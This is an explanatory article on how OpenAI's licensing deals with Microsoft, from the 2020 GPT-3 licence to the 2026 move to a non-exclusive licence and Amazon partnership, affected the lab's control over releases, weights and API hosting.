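# Can an AI lab that licenses its model to a large corporation keep control over releases and API access?

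## The GPT-3 licence of 2020 and the question it raised

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model from the San Francisco company OpenAI. GPT-3 was then the largest language model in the world, and OpenAI had been offering access to it for about three months. The same day, OpenAI told its customers that nothing would change for them.

An AI developer (the lab) that licenses its model in this way gets money and computing power that it would struggle to find elsewhere, but it also gives a much larger company (the licensee) rights over the model. How much say does the lab then keep over who gets the model, in what form, and when? OpenAI and Microsoft have reopened that question several times since 2020, and any lab whose main investor also wants to use its models has to face it.

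### Models, weights, APIs and clouds

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Most of what it can do depends on its weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training as the program works through text. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model*, GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on nearly half a trillion words. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model on suitable machines, alter it and build it into other software.

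An API, or application programming interface, gives away much less, because the lab keeps the model and a customer's software only sends it text and receives text back over the internet. OpenAI opened such a service as a private trial in June 2020 and gave three reasons for preferring it to publishing the model (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would pay for research. Models of this size were too costly for most small firms to run themselves. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the service, whereas it could do nothing about harmful use of a model that people had already downloaded. Customers could tune the model with their own examples, but only inside OpenAI's service, and they never held a copy.

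Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, rents out computers in its data centres and competes with those of Amazon and Google. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an Azure supercomputer with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics cards, which Microsoft ranked fifth in the world, as VentureBeat reported. The API, which OpenAI called its own, also ran on hardware owned by Microsoft, its investor, before the licence was announced.

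### Why OpenAI needed a rich partner

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that promised research free from any need to make money. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) describes how that plan came under strain. Wealthy backers had endowed OpenAI with $1 billion, but its experiments were expensive. Teaching software to play the video game Dota 2 probably cost millions of dollars in computing alone. Good researchers were also expensive, and OpenAI paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Many rival labs belonged to companies with their own clouds and did not pay market rates for server time. In early 2018, Elon Musk, the biggest early donor, reduced his commitment and left the board.

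OpenAI looked for cheap computing almost from the start. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that in 2016 OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million in committed funds. Sam Altman, who would become OpenAI's chief executive, then negotiated a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft, spread over three years. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers for the Dota work. A Microsoft executive called the cost a non-starter, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Many of these documents come from a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI and lost, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Musk's side chose them to support its case, but the emails and slides came from the companies themselves.

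InfoQ gave estimates of between $4.6 million and $12 million for the cost of training GPT-3. A lab with a billion dollars in backing could afford that once, but OpenAI expected to keep building larger models. The first GPT model had 117 million weights, the second 1.5 billion and the third 175 billion.

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company under its non-profit, with the first investors' profits capped at 100 times their stake. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to Microsoft (2019), the two companies would build supercomputing technology together, OpenAI would move its services to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising new technology. OpenAI (2019) added that Microsoft would be its exclusive cloud provider. It said it would license some of its technology because building a product, the obvious way to cover its computing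 costs, would change its focus. It still launched a product eleven months later. The licences were to cover only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI meant a system with world-expert mastery of more fields than any one human.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and that it would refuse any licence that went against its mission. But according to GeekWire's account of the court papers, the 2019 deal itself gave Microsoft a commercial licence to that technology. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the 2019 licence was a framework that left the licensing of each model to a later decision.

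### Two announcements of one deal

In September 2020, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, announced that the company would "exclusively license GPT-3", use it in its own products and build new ones on it for customers (Microsoft, 2020). He presented the deal as one that "democratizes" AI and puts it within reach of researchers, hobbyists and businesses. He added that OpenAI would continue to offer GPT-3 and other models through "its own Azure-hosted API".

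OpenAI (2020) said that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services" and that the deal had "no impact" on access through the API. It did not use the word "exclusive". Neither company disclosed the price or the terms.

The announcements are puzzling together. An exclusive licence normally shuts out others, and can legally shut out even the owner, yet OpenAI was going to keep supplying the same model to outside developers. VentureBeat wrote that the implications "weren't immediately clear". A Microsoft spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model* that exclusivity meant "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model", so that Microsoft could build the model's abilities directly into its products. Gizmodo then asked which areas of exclusivity Microsoft was claiming, and got no immediate reply.

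MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) gave the clearest reading a day later. Users OpenAI approved could still send text to GPT-3 and receive its output, but only Microsoft would have the underlying code and be free to embed, repurpose and modify the model. Although everyone spoke of "code", the licence presumably covered GPT-3's weights too, since nobody can run or modify the model without them. Scott's talk of democratizing AI was compatible with the critics' talk of closing it, because Scott meant access to the output and the critics meant access to the model.

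### What the critics objected to

MIT Technology Review criticised the licence on two grounds. First, OpenAI had raised its first billion dollars on the promise that it would stand apart from financial incentives, but its work was now enriching one of the world's richest companies. Second, only very wealthy companies could afford the computing that advanced AI required, which gave them outsize influence over the field, and OpenAI had once seemed to offer an alternative to them.

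The magazine also recalled that when OpenAI declined to release GPT-2 in early 2019, many people guessed it wanted to keep the model to license later. OpenAI's publication of the full GPT-2 in November 2019, four months after Microsoft's investment, counts against that guess. InfoQ noted that OpenAI published it after seeing "no strong evidence of misuse".

GeekWire collected reactions in Seattle. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI" because it was effectively a for-profit company. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. He said that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with the corporate labs, and that Microsoft was better set up to do the licensing. He did not regard GPT-3 as a fundamental advance, since it only scaled up existing technology. Greg Gottesman, whose start-up studio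 was building prototypes on GPT-3, hoped that the platform would stay open. OpenAI had assured developers that their access would continue, but the engineer Jay Alammar warned in Tech Brew's *Microsoft Will Exclusively License OpenAI’s GPT-3 Model* that some start-ups would have to adapt and ration their use.

Musk made the strongest criticism, tweeting that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He was not a neutral observer, as he had left OpenAI's board two years before. According to notes of a Microsoft meeting that October, which GeekWire found in a court order, executives discussed the perception that Microsoft was "effectively owning" OpenAI. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told them to give Musk's view some thought. The notes are evidence that Microsoft worried about how the deal looked, but not that it had captured OpenAI.

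Most of these objections concern money and motive, which are poor guides to control, because a commercial lab can still decide for itself what to release and even a well-meaning non-profit can sign that power away. Musk did make a claim about control when he used the word "captured", but he treated control as something a lab either has or lacks, whereas in September 2020 OpenAI had kept some decisions and given up at least one.

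### Five release decisions

It helps to take the decisions separately. A lab has release autonomy to the extent that it can make these five without the licensee's consent:

1. Publishing research, which means telling the public how a model works and how the lab trained it. OpenAI had already published a paper on GPT-3 before the licence.
2. Releasing weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and did not do it with GPT-3.
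3. Offering an API and choosing its users. OpenAI had tens of thousands of applications for its API, and it reviewed each proposed product before letting it go live.
4. Choosing where the API is hosted, that is, whose cloud it runs on. OpenAI had narrowed this choice to one company in 2019, when it made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider.
5. Holding back or withdrawing a model. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 for months, and it could end any customer's access to the GPT-3 API. A licensee with its own copy is harder to cut off.

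If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2021, all of Microsoft's competitors would have had free access to the model that Microsoft had licensed. A lab that wants to sell another licence therefore has a reason not to publish its weights, even if no clause forbids it.

A lab can have the right to make a decision without having the power to make it. It has formal authority if the law or the contract leaves the decision to the lab, and real authority if its choice is what actually happens. Brockman's option to refuse a licence was a claim to formal authority. The wording of the contract doesn't show whether OpenAI also had the real authority to refuse, given that Microsoft supplied both the money and the machines.

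### The deals from 2019 to 2026

The GPT-3 licence was the second of seven deals. The third, an investment in March 2021, became public only in January 2023, when Microsoft (2023) and OpenAI (2023) mentioned it while announcing the fourth. The later terms come from Microsoft (2025), OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| Date | Main terms | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and preferred commercial partner | OpenAI |
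| September 2020 | Microsoft takes an exclusive licence to GPT-3; OpenAI keeps its own API, hosted on Azure | Microsoft |
| March 2021 | Microsoft agrees to invest up to $2 billion more | GeekWire |
| January 2023 | Microsoft invests a further $10 billion; each company may commercialise the resulting technology independently | GeekWire; Microsoft |
| January 2025 | Microsoft swaps exclusivity on new computing capacity for a right of first refusal; the API stays exclusive to Azure | Microsoft |
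| October 2025 | Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and keeps exclusive rights to its technology, and Azure's exclusivity on the API, until AGI; OpenAI commits to $250 billion more of Azure services and may release some open-weight models | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence becomes non-exclusive and runs through 2032; OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud | OpenAI |

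## What an exclusive licence leaves the lab free to do

OpenAI could give Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3 and still sell the model itself, because a lab's freedom depends more on which uses of the model the contract covers than on the word "exclusive".

### Exclusive, sole and non-exclusive licences

The UK government's *Licensing intellectual property* describes a licence as permission to do something that would otherwise infringe the owner's rights. Granting a licence does not transfer ownership, and the type of licence determines what else the owner may do with its property.

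The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, Section 92* (1988) defines an exclusive licence as a signed, written licence that lets the licensee exercise a right "to the exclusion of all other persons, including the person granting the licence". A lab that granted one over every use of a model could no longer run the model itself. The law firm Harper James describes two less restrictive types. Under a sole licence, the owner may still use the property but may not license anyone else for the same use. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner may use the property and license it to others.

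In the United States, an exclusive licence counts as a transfer of ownership of the rights it covers, and the licensee can sue anyone who infringes them, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright Interests Exclusive Licensee*. A non-exclusive licence transfers no ownership.

These rules come from copyright law, which may not cover a model's weights because no human author writes them. But a lab can also protect weights by keeping them secret and sharing them only under contract. The three types of licence still matter then, because the lab can promise in the contract to supply only one company.

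### How a lab can keep selling a model it has licensed exclusively

The simplest way for a lab to keep control over API access is to reserve that right when it grants the licence. Murgitroyd's *Should Exclusive Licenses Come With A Health Warning?* recounts a 2017 patent case, Illumina v Premaitha, in which an English court accepted that a licence could be exclusive even though the owner had reserved some rights, including a non-exclusive licence to the Hong Kong government.

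The lab can also limit the licensee's field of use. Gowling WLG's *Basics of patent law assignment and licensing* says the parties may divide exclusivity by territory, field of technology, sales channel or product type. One company might get exclusive rights to a model for office software while another gets them for medical software. US copyright law also lets an owner transfer any subdivision of its rights separately, according to the notes to the statute on GovInfo. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has a limit of this kind, which has excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights since October 2025.

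A licensee that can sublicense can pass its permission on to others. Mewburn Ellis' *Introduction to technology licensing* advises the parties to settle sublicensing in the contract, partly because the owner may want to control the quality of what other firms make. An AI lab also has to worry about who gets the model, because a licensee that can sublicense freely can supply it to a company that the lab has turned away.

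Finally, exclusivity can expire. OpenAI and Microsoft at first tied the end of Microsoft's rights to a technical milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than a date. Their 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), and gave Microsoft no rights to technology that came after AGI. In October 2025 the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI.

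Because parties have so much freedom in drafting a licence, its label is a poor guide to its content. In a British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, over photographs that Getty held under licence. Getty could sue over them only if its licences were exclusive, so Stability disputed that they were. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Exclusive licences key takeaways from Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) reports that the judge examined 14 sample licences and found only seven exclusive under English law. Several were not exclusive because they named more than one Getty company as licensee. Two later licences were exclusive because the copyright owners had licensed a single company, which could then sublicense to its affiliates.

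Stability also pointed to a clause in five of the licences that seemed to let the copyright owners exploit their pictures alongside Getty. The judge read the clause as a list of rights the owners had kept, and held that an exclusive licence need not cover every right an owner has.

The answer can also change with the governing law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that under New York law, an owner and a licensee can share an exclusive licence. A contract that counts as an exclusive licence under New York law could therefore be only a sole licence under English law.

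### What OpenAI kept

Microsoft's Satya Nadella described the licence in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra, Nadella said that Microsoft's investments in 2019, 2021 and 2023 had given it OpenAI's "know-how" and an "exclusive" licence to use and sell the technology. OpenAI had nevertheless kept the right to commercialise the technology itself. Nadella said he understood this to be integral to the non-profit's mission.

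Nadella told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). He had an interest in stressing what OpenAI had kept, since Microsoft was a defendant and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that it had gained control. The jury never had to decide whether that distinction was valid, because it found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

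A joint statement from OpenAI and Microsoft in February 2026 is better evidence than Nadella's word for the narrower point that OpenAI could still sell its own models. The companies said that Microsoft "maintains its exclusive license" across OpenAI's models and products (OpenAI, 2026). They added that customers could buy access to the APIs from Microsoft or directly from OpenAI, so both companies were selling the same models.

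By the English definitions, the GPT-3 licence was either a sole licence or an exclusive licence with some rights reserved. If OpenAI had reserved only its API, it would have needed Microsoft's permission to launch ChatGPT, a consumer product, in November 2022. Under a sole licence, it could have launched any product without permission. Nadella's account is consistent with OpenAI having that broader freedom, but he was describing three deals together. When the companies announced the licence in 2020, the only use they said OpenAI would keep was the API.

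### Three requests

Suppose a lab has licensed a model to one large corporation and then receives three requests. A rival cloud company wants the weights to run the model and sell access to it. A hospital wants API access to summarise patients' notes. A university wants the weights to study how the model works. The table shows which requests the lab may grant if its contract contains no other restrictions.

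| Request | Exclusive, nothing reserved | Exclusive, API reserved | Sole | Non-exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cloud wants the weights | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hospital wants API access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University wants the weights | Only if research is outside the licence | Only if research is outside the licence | Only if research is outside the licence | Yes |

The hospital's request for API access is the easiest to meet because running an API counts as the lab's own use of the model, which a sole licence permits. The rival cloud wants the same rights as the licensee, so the lab must refuse unless the licence is non-exclusive.

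Whether the lab can grant the university's request for weights depends on the licence's field of use. If the licence covers only commercial use, the lab can supply the weights for research, though it would be wise to forbid the university to pass them on. If the licence covers every use, the lab must refuse. With a reserved API or a sole licence, it could still let the researchers send the model as many test questions as they liked, but they could not examine its internal workings.

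For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI would have refused the rival cloud's request but granted the hospital's, provided that it approved the hospital's project. It would probably have refused the university too. MIT Technology Review reported that only Microsoft would have the underlying code, although the undisclosed terms may have included an exception for research.

### The reassuring argument

Altman thought that OpenAI had given up very little. In October 2020, the month after Musk tweeted that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, Altman sent him a text message, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reproduces. OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to compete with Google's DeepMind, Altman wrote, and Microsoft was the way to get them "with the least compromise". Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 for its own products, "but we still get to retain autonomy to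 release our work ourselves". As his example, Altman gave API access. His argument runs as follows:

1. The licence covers only Microsoft's use of GPT-3 in its own products.
2. OpenAI has reserved the right to offer GPT-3 through its API.
3. Therefore OpenAI's autonomy over releases is intact.

Musk replied that it was a mistake to be or appear hypocritical, and that OpenAI should at least change its name. He didn't dispute the argument, though there is much in it to dispute.

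The licence covers more than Microsoft's own use, because many of Microsoft's "own products" are cloud services that other companies use to build their own. By February 2026 Microsoft was selling API access to OpenAI's models. The licence had also grown well beyond "a copy of GPT-3". Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella, under cross-examination, described a right to place 20 full-time Microsoft employees inside OpenAI and a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how Microsoft commercialised the technology.

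Altman's best reply is that OpenAI can still sell access too, so the hospital has two suppliers where it might have had one. That is a fair answer about offering the model, but it doesn't help a lab that wants to refuse someone. If OpenAI cuts off a customer for generating political spam, and the customer can get the same model from Microsoft, the refusal works only if Microsoft refuses as well. MSPoweruser's *Elon Musk accused Microsoft of capturing OpenAI* remarked that Microsoft could "presumably be trusted" not to misuse GPT-3. Even if that is true, OpenAI no longer controls a decision that it has to trust Microsoft to enforce.

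The claim that OpenAI reserved its API is much stronger. The API had to run on Microsoft's cloud, but that condition restricted where it ran, not who could use it. Reserving one model did not guarantee the same for the next, but OpenAI was still selling API access directly more than five years after Altman's message. By then the reservation, or something like it, had lasted through several generations of models and at least three renegotiations.

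The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because they concern only one form of release. Altman wrote of releasing "our work", but his example was API access. A lab can also release its work by publishing the weights, and OpenAI cannot let everyone download GPT-3's weights if only Microsoft may have them.

A lab may later want an option that it gave up in an exclusive licence, and by then it may need the licensee's consent to get it back. OpenAI had already chosen an API over publishing GPT-3, so in 2020 Altman could reasonably have replied that the licence took away only an option that OpenAI did not want. But in October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria, which implies that it had not been free to do so before.

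Altman's premises therefore support a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. OpenAI could still offer an API and choose its own customers. But it had given up the freedom to publish GPT-3's weights, and it could no longer withdraw the model completely, because Microsoft had a copy.

### The change to a non-exclusive licence

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft's licence would become non-exclusive. PPC Land (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI could grant comparable rights to other companies without breaching its agreement with Microsoft, which is what the term ordinarily means in law. OpenAI can now agree to the rival cloud's request. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) noted that OpenAI could sell its models through Google, for example, if the two companies agreed a deal. If copyright covers the models at all, Microsoft has presumably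 also lost the right to sue infringers itself, since in the United States a licensee needs exclusivity to sue.

Little changes for the hospital, because OpenAI could already serve it. The hospital may now have a wider choice of clouds, since OpenAI can offer its products on any of them. The university's position is less certain. A non-exclusive licence does not by itself prevent OpenAI from giving researchers the weights or publishing them. But a contract can contain promises besides the licence, and the companies did not say in April whether the capability criteria for open-weight models still applied.

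OpenAI can therefore grant access to more parties, but it cannot withdraw the rights it gave Microsoft, whose licence to models and products still runs through 2032. Making a licence non-exclusive ends the licensee's power to keep others out without limiting what the licensee itself can do. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights covered the models' architecture and weights, as well as the code for running and fine-tuning them.

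In one respect Microsoft's rights are firmer than they were in 2019, because they now last until a fixed date, whatever OpenAI invents before then. Under the original contract, they would have ended when AGI arrived. The October 2025 agreement extended them to models built after AGI, and The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reported that the April agreement removed the AGI clause entirely.

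One change to the payments also favoured Microsoft, which no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its own revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap, according to Axios. If the hospital buys access from OpenAI, Microsoft gets a share of the money until the cap is reached, but if it buys from Microsoft, OpenAI gets no share.

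It is also unclear what happens when the licence ends. The companies described it as a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032". This could mean that Microsoft must stop using OpenAI's models at the end of that year. It could also mean that Microsoft would stop receiving new models but could keep running the ones it has. In that case, OpenAI would never regain sole control of any model it had supplied by then.

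## Who may offer the API, and on whose cloud

A hospital that wants help with its patients' notes can buy access to OpenAI's models from OpenAI or from Microsoft. Until April 2026, the notes went to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, either way, because OpenAI had promised Microsoft that its API would run only there. Under such a term, known as API hosting exclusivity, a lab can sell access to its model but cannot choose whose computers run it.

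### Three meanings of open access

People who call an API open may mean that anyone can apply to use it, that the lab rather than its investor sets the terms, or that the lab can run it on any cloud. OpenAI's deals with Microsoft restricted only the last of these.

None of the terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced between 2019 and 2026 limited who could apply to OpenAI for access or whom OpenAI could accept. OpenAI also kept control of the terms for customers who bought from it directly. In 2020 it reviewed each customer's product before launch, and it still publishes its own prices. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, it charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Microsoft (2026) lists the same basic prices on Azure.

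OpenAI had given up its choice of cloud in 2019, before it had an API to host, so it had no such choice left to lose when it licensed GPT-3. This helps explain how OpenAI could assure its customers in 2020 that nothing would change for them.

### The terms of October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft loosened the hosting terms but kept the main restriction, Azure's exclusivity on the API. It would last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI also announced that it could now develop some products with other companies, which implies that it could not before. Joint products that were "API products" had to run on Azure, but non-API products could run on any cloud.

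Suppose OpenAI and a legal publisher build an application that lawyers use to search old cases. That is a finished product that people use directly, so the publisher could run it on Amazon's cloud. If they instead build a service that law firms' software can call, it is an API product and has to run on Azure.

The agreement made an exception for US national security customers, to whom OpenAI could give API access on any cloud. The companies did not explain why, but the likely reason is that some agencies keep their systems on another company's cloud and cannot easily send sensitive data elsewhere. The exception suggests that the choice of host affects who can use the API.

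Neither company published a definition of an API product, and some products are hard to classify. One example is an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as checking an invoice, asking the supplier about it and then paying it. An agent looks like a finished product to the manager who assigns the work, but it sends a model one request after another, as any API customer does. Four months later, OpenAI agreed to sell a platform for agents through Amazon.

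### Amazon's investment

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it. Amazon would pay $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion in the following months, if certain conditions were met. The companies also agreed on three ways of bringing OpenAI's technology to Amazon and its customers:

- Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of agents.
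- OpenAI and AWS would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents. AWS customers would reach it through Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers.
- OpenAI would help to customise models for the applications that Amazon offers to its own customers.

OpenAI committed to buying much more computing from AWS as part of the deal. It also had a strong reason to preserve the arrangement, since *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that Amazon's remaining $35 billion would lapse if the cloud partnership ended. A dispute with Microsoft over hosting could therefore have cost OpenAI far more than one product's sales.

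### Stateless and stateful services

Whether the Amazon deal was compatible with Microsoft's rights depended on a technical distinction. An API is stateless if it stores nothing between requests. Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software sends the complaint to a model through an ordinary API and asks what to do, and the model replies that it needs the order record. When the software has found the record, it sends a second request, which must include the original complaint and the model's reply along with the record. Otherwise the model would receive the order record without the complaint.

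With a stateful service, the shop hands over the whole job once. The service stores the complaint, looks up the order, decides on a refund and waits overnight for a manager to approve it. In the morning it resumes where it stopped, with a record of what it has done and which of the shop's systems it may use.

OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) presents the environment mainly as a convenience. Developers who use a stateless API have to work out how to store information, call other software, handle errors and resume interrupted tasks. The environment would do that work for them.

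But each time the agent in a stateful service needs to decide something about the kettle, the service sends text to the model and gets text back. If that exchange counts as a stateless API call, Azure has to host it, so Microsoft would run the model while AWS stored the agent's memory and managed its tools. If it counts as an internal step in a larger product, AWS could run everything, including the model.

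OpenAI's announcements suggest the second arrangement but do not quite confirm it. OpenAI said the environment "runs natively" in Bedrock, and that the computing capacity it was buying from AWS, on Amazon's Trainium chips, would support it.

### The joint statement of 27 February

On the day of the Amazon announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the new deals did not change the October terms, and that their agreements had always allowed partnerships like the one with Amazon. Azure remained the exclusive host of "stateless OpenAI APIs". Any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from its work with another company, "including Amazon", would also run on Azure.

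Frontier would also stay on Microsoft's Azure, even though AWS was going to distribute it. According to *OpenAI's big investment from AWS comes with something else*, the application itself would run on Azure, and AWS customers would reach it and manage their agents through Bedrock.

The October announcement distinguished API products from everything else and did not use the word "stateless". Adding the word helped OpenAI, because it suggested that a stateful API could run on another cloud. The sentence about calls arising from the Amazon partnership helped Microsoft, because a stateful agent may still make stateless calls to the model. Both companies could therefore sign the statement and still believe they were right about the Amazon deal.

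The companies said that OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft had always covered sales through other clouds, so Microsoft would get part of what OpenAI earned through AWS. Microsoft presumably worried less about losing payments from OpenAI than about customers no longer needing Azure to use OpenAI's models.

### The threat to sue

On 18 March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon (summarised for Reuters in Tanna, 2026, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*). Microsoft executives thought the plan to offer Frontier through AWS was not feasible and would break "the spirit, if not the letter" of the agreement. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. The companies were in talks to settle the matter before Frontier's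 launch.

*Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Amazon and OpenAI had said they were building a system that worked around the Microsoft contract. That could mean a system that complied with the contract or, as Microsoft evidently feared, one that exploited a gap in it.

Anonymous sources reported the threat, and Reuters could not immediately verify it. On the record, a Microsoft spokesperson quoted the joint statement's sentence about stateless APIs and expressed confidence that OpenAI would live up to "this legal obligation", according to the later Reuters report reproduced in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026). So Microsoft regarded the exclusivity as enforceable, whether or not it was close to suing.

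It is less clear whether Microsoft would have won. Its executives partly conceded that the wording of the agreement might favour the other side when they appealed to its spirit "if not the letter". But the threat could work without a certain victory, because a long lawsuit would have left AWS customers unsure whether they could rely on the new service, and $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on conditions that OpenAI had yet to meet.

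### The April settlement

Microsoft never sued, and on 27 April 2026 the companies announced an agreement that let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. The Information reported that OpenAI's plan to sell through AWS was the immediate trigger for the talks and that Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes personally, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

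Until the day the agreement was amended, Microsoft was the only cloud provider that could offer OpenAI's API on its own platform (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership*, 2026). Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, wrote that the deal seemed to give Microsoft's "official blessing" to what was already happening. That fairly describes OpenAI's partnerships, since it already had deals with Amazon and Google, but it understates the change to the API. The amendment also gave OpenAI more than it had needed for the Amazon deal. OpenAI could now sell an ordinary stateless API through AWS as well, so it no longer had to argue that an agent platform was stateful.

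OpenAI gave up its share of Microsoft's resale revenue in exchange for ending exclusivity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The Decoder reports that this share had been 20%.

The terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced also require OpenAI to launch its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the features they need. Read literally, this oddly worded exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support them. Suppose a new model needs a kind of server that Azure lacks, and Microsoft decides not to buy any. OpenAI may then launch the model elsewhere. But if Azure has the servers and Microsoft wants them for its own models, the exception does not apply, and OpenAI has to wait.

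Foley paraphrased the exception as covering cases where Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", which would free OpenAI in both examples. That is the more sensible arrangement, and the full contract may well be written that way. The companies also did not announce how long Azure's lead must last. If there is no minimum, OpenAI could release a model on Azure and then on AWS later the same day.

### Whether the hosting terms delayed anyone

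The best evidence of a delay is how quickly OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock after the settlement. On 28 April, the next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-5.5, then its best model, was available there in a limited preview, together with its coding tool Codex and a service for running agents. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had said the day before that OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock customers within a few weeks. Engineers could not have done all the work overnight, so AWS and OpenAI had presumably prepared the launch in advance, and the contract with Microsoft was presumably the last obstacle.

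AWS customers still had to wait for general availability before they could rely on the models for live products. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex became generally available on Bedrock on 1 June, at the same prices OpenAI charged its own customers, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026). At first they ran only in AWS's US regions, as The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services* reported.

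The models OpenAI released later in 2026 are a better test of the rule that products ship first on Azure. The table compares five of them.

| Model | OpenAI and Azure, 2026 | Amazon's and Google's clouds, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Both began a gradual release on 3 September | Google test announced 21 October; on Bedrock by 1 November |
| GPT-6 Sol | On Azure on 22 September | On Bedrock by 1 November |
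| GPT-6 Luna | On Azure on 22 September | Google test announced 21 October; on Bedrock by 1 November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Both on 17 November | Unconfirmed on 1 December |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Both on 17 November | Unconfirmed on 1 December |

For three of the five models, the table gives both OpenAI's release date and Azure's, and the two match. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in phases on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and Microsoft began offering it the same day through a limited access programme (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). On 17 November both companies released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, including through OpenAI's API. Azure's priority did not delay these three models for OpenAI's direct customers by even a day. The Azure date for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna comes from *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents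 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026).

Customers of the other clouds waited, but it is hard to say how long. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026) listed all three GPT-6 models on Bedrock on 1 November, 59 days after the first release of GPT-6 Astra and 40 days after the Azure release of the other two. These figures are upper limits on the wait, because the article was about access from Canada and US customers may have had the models well before then.

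Google's customers first got to test GPT-6 Astra 48 days after its release. Microsoft's priority can hardly explain that gap, because Google and OpenAI did not announce a deal until 21 October. Priority can account for a delay of a few hours or days, but the rest more likely came from negotiating a contract and adapting the model to Google's machines.

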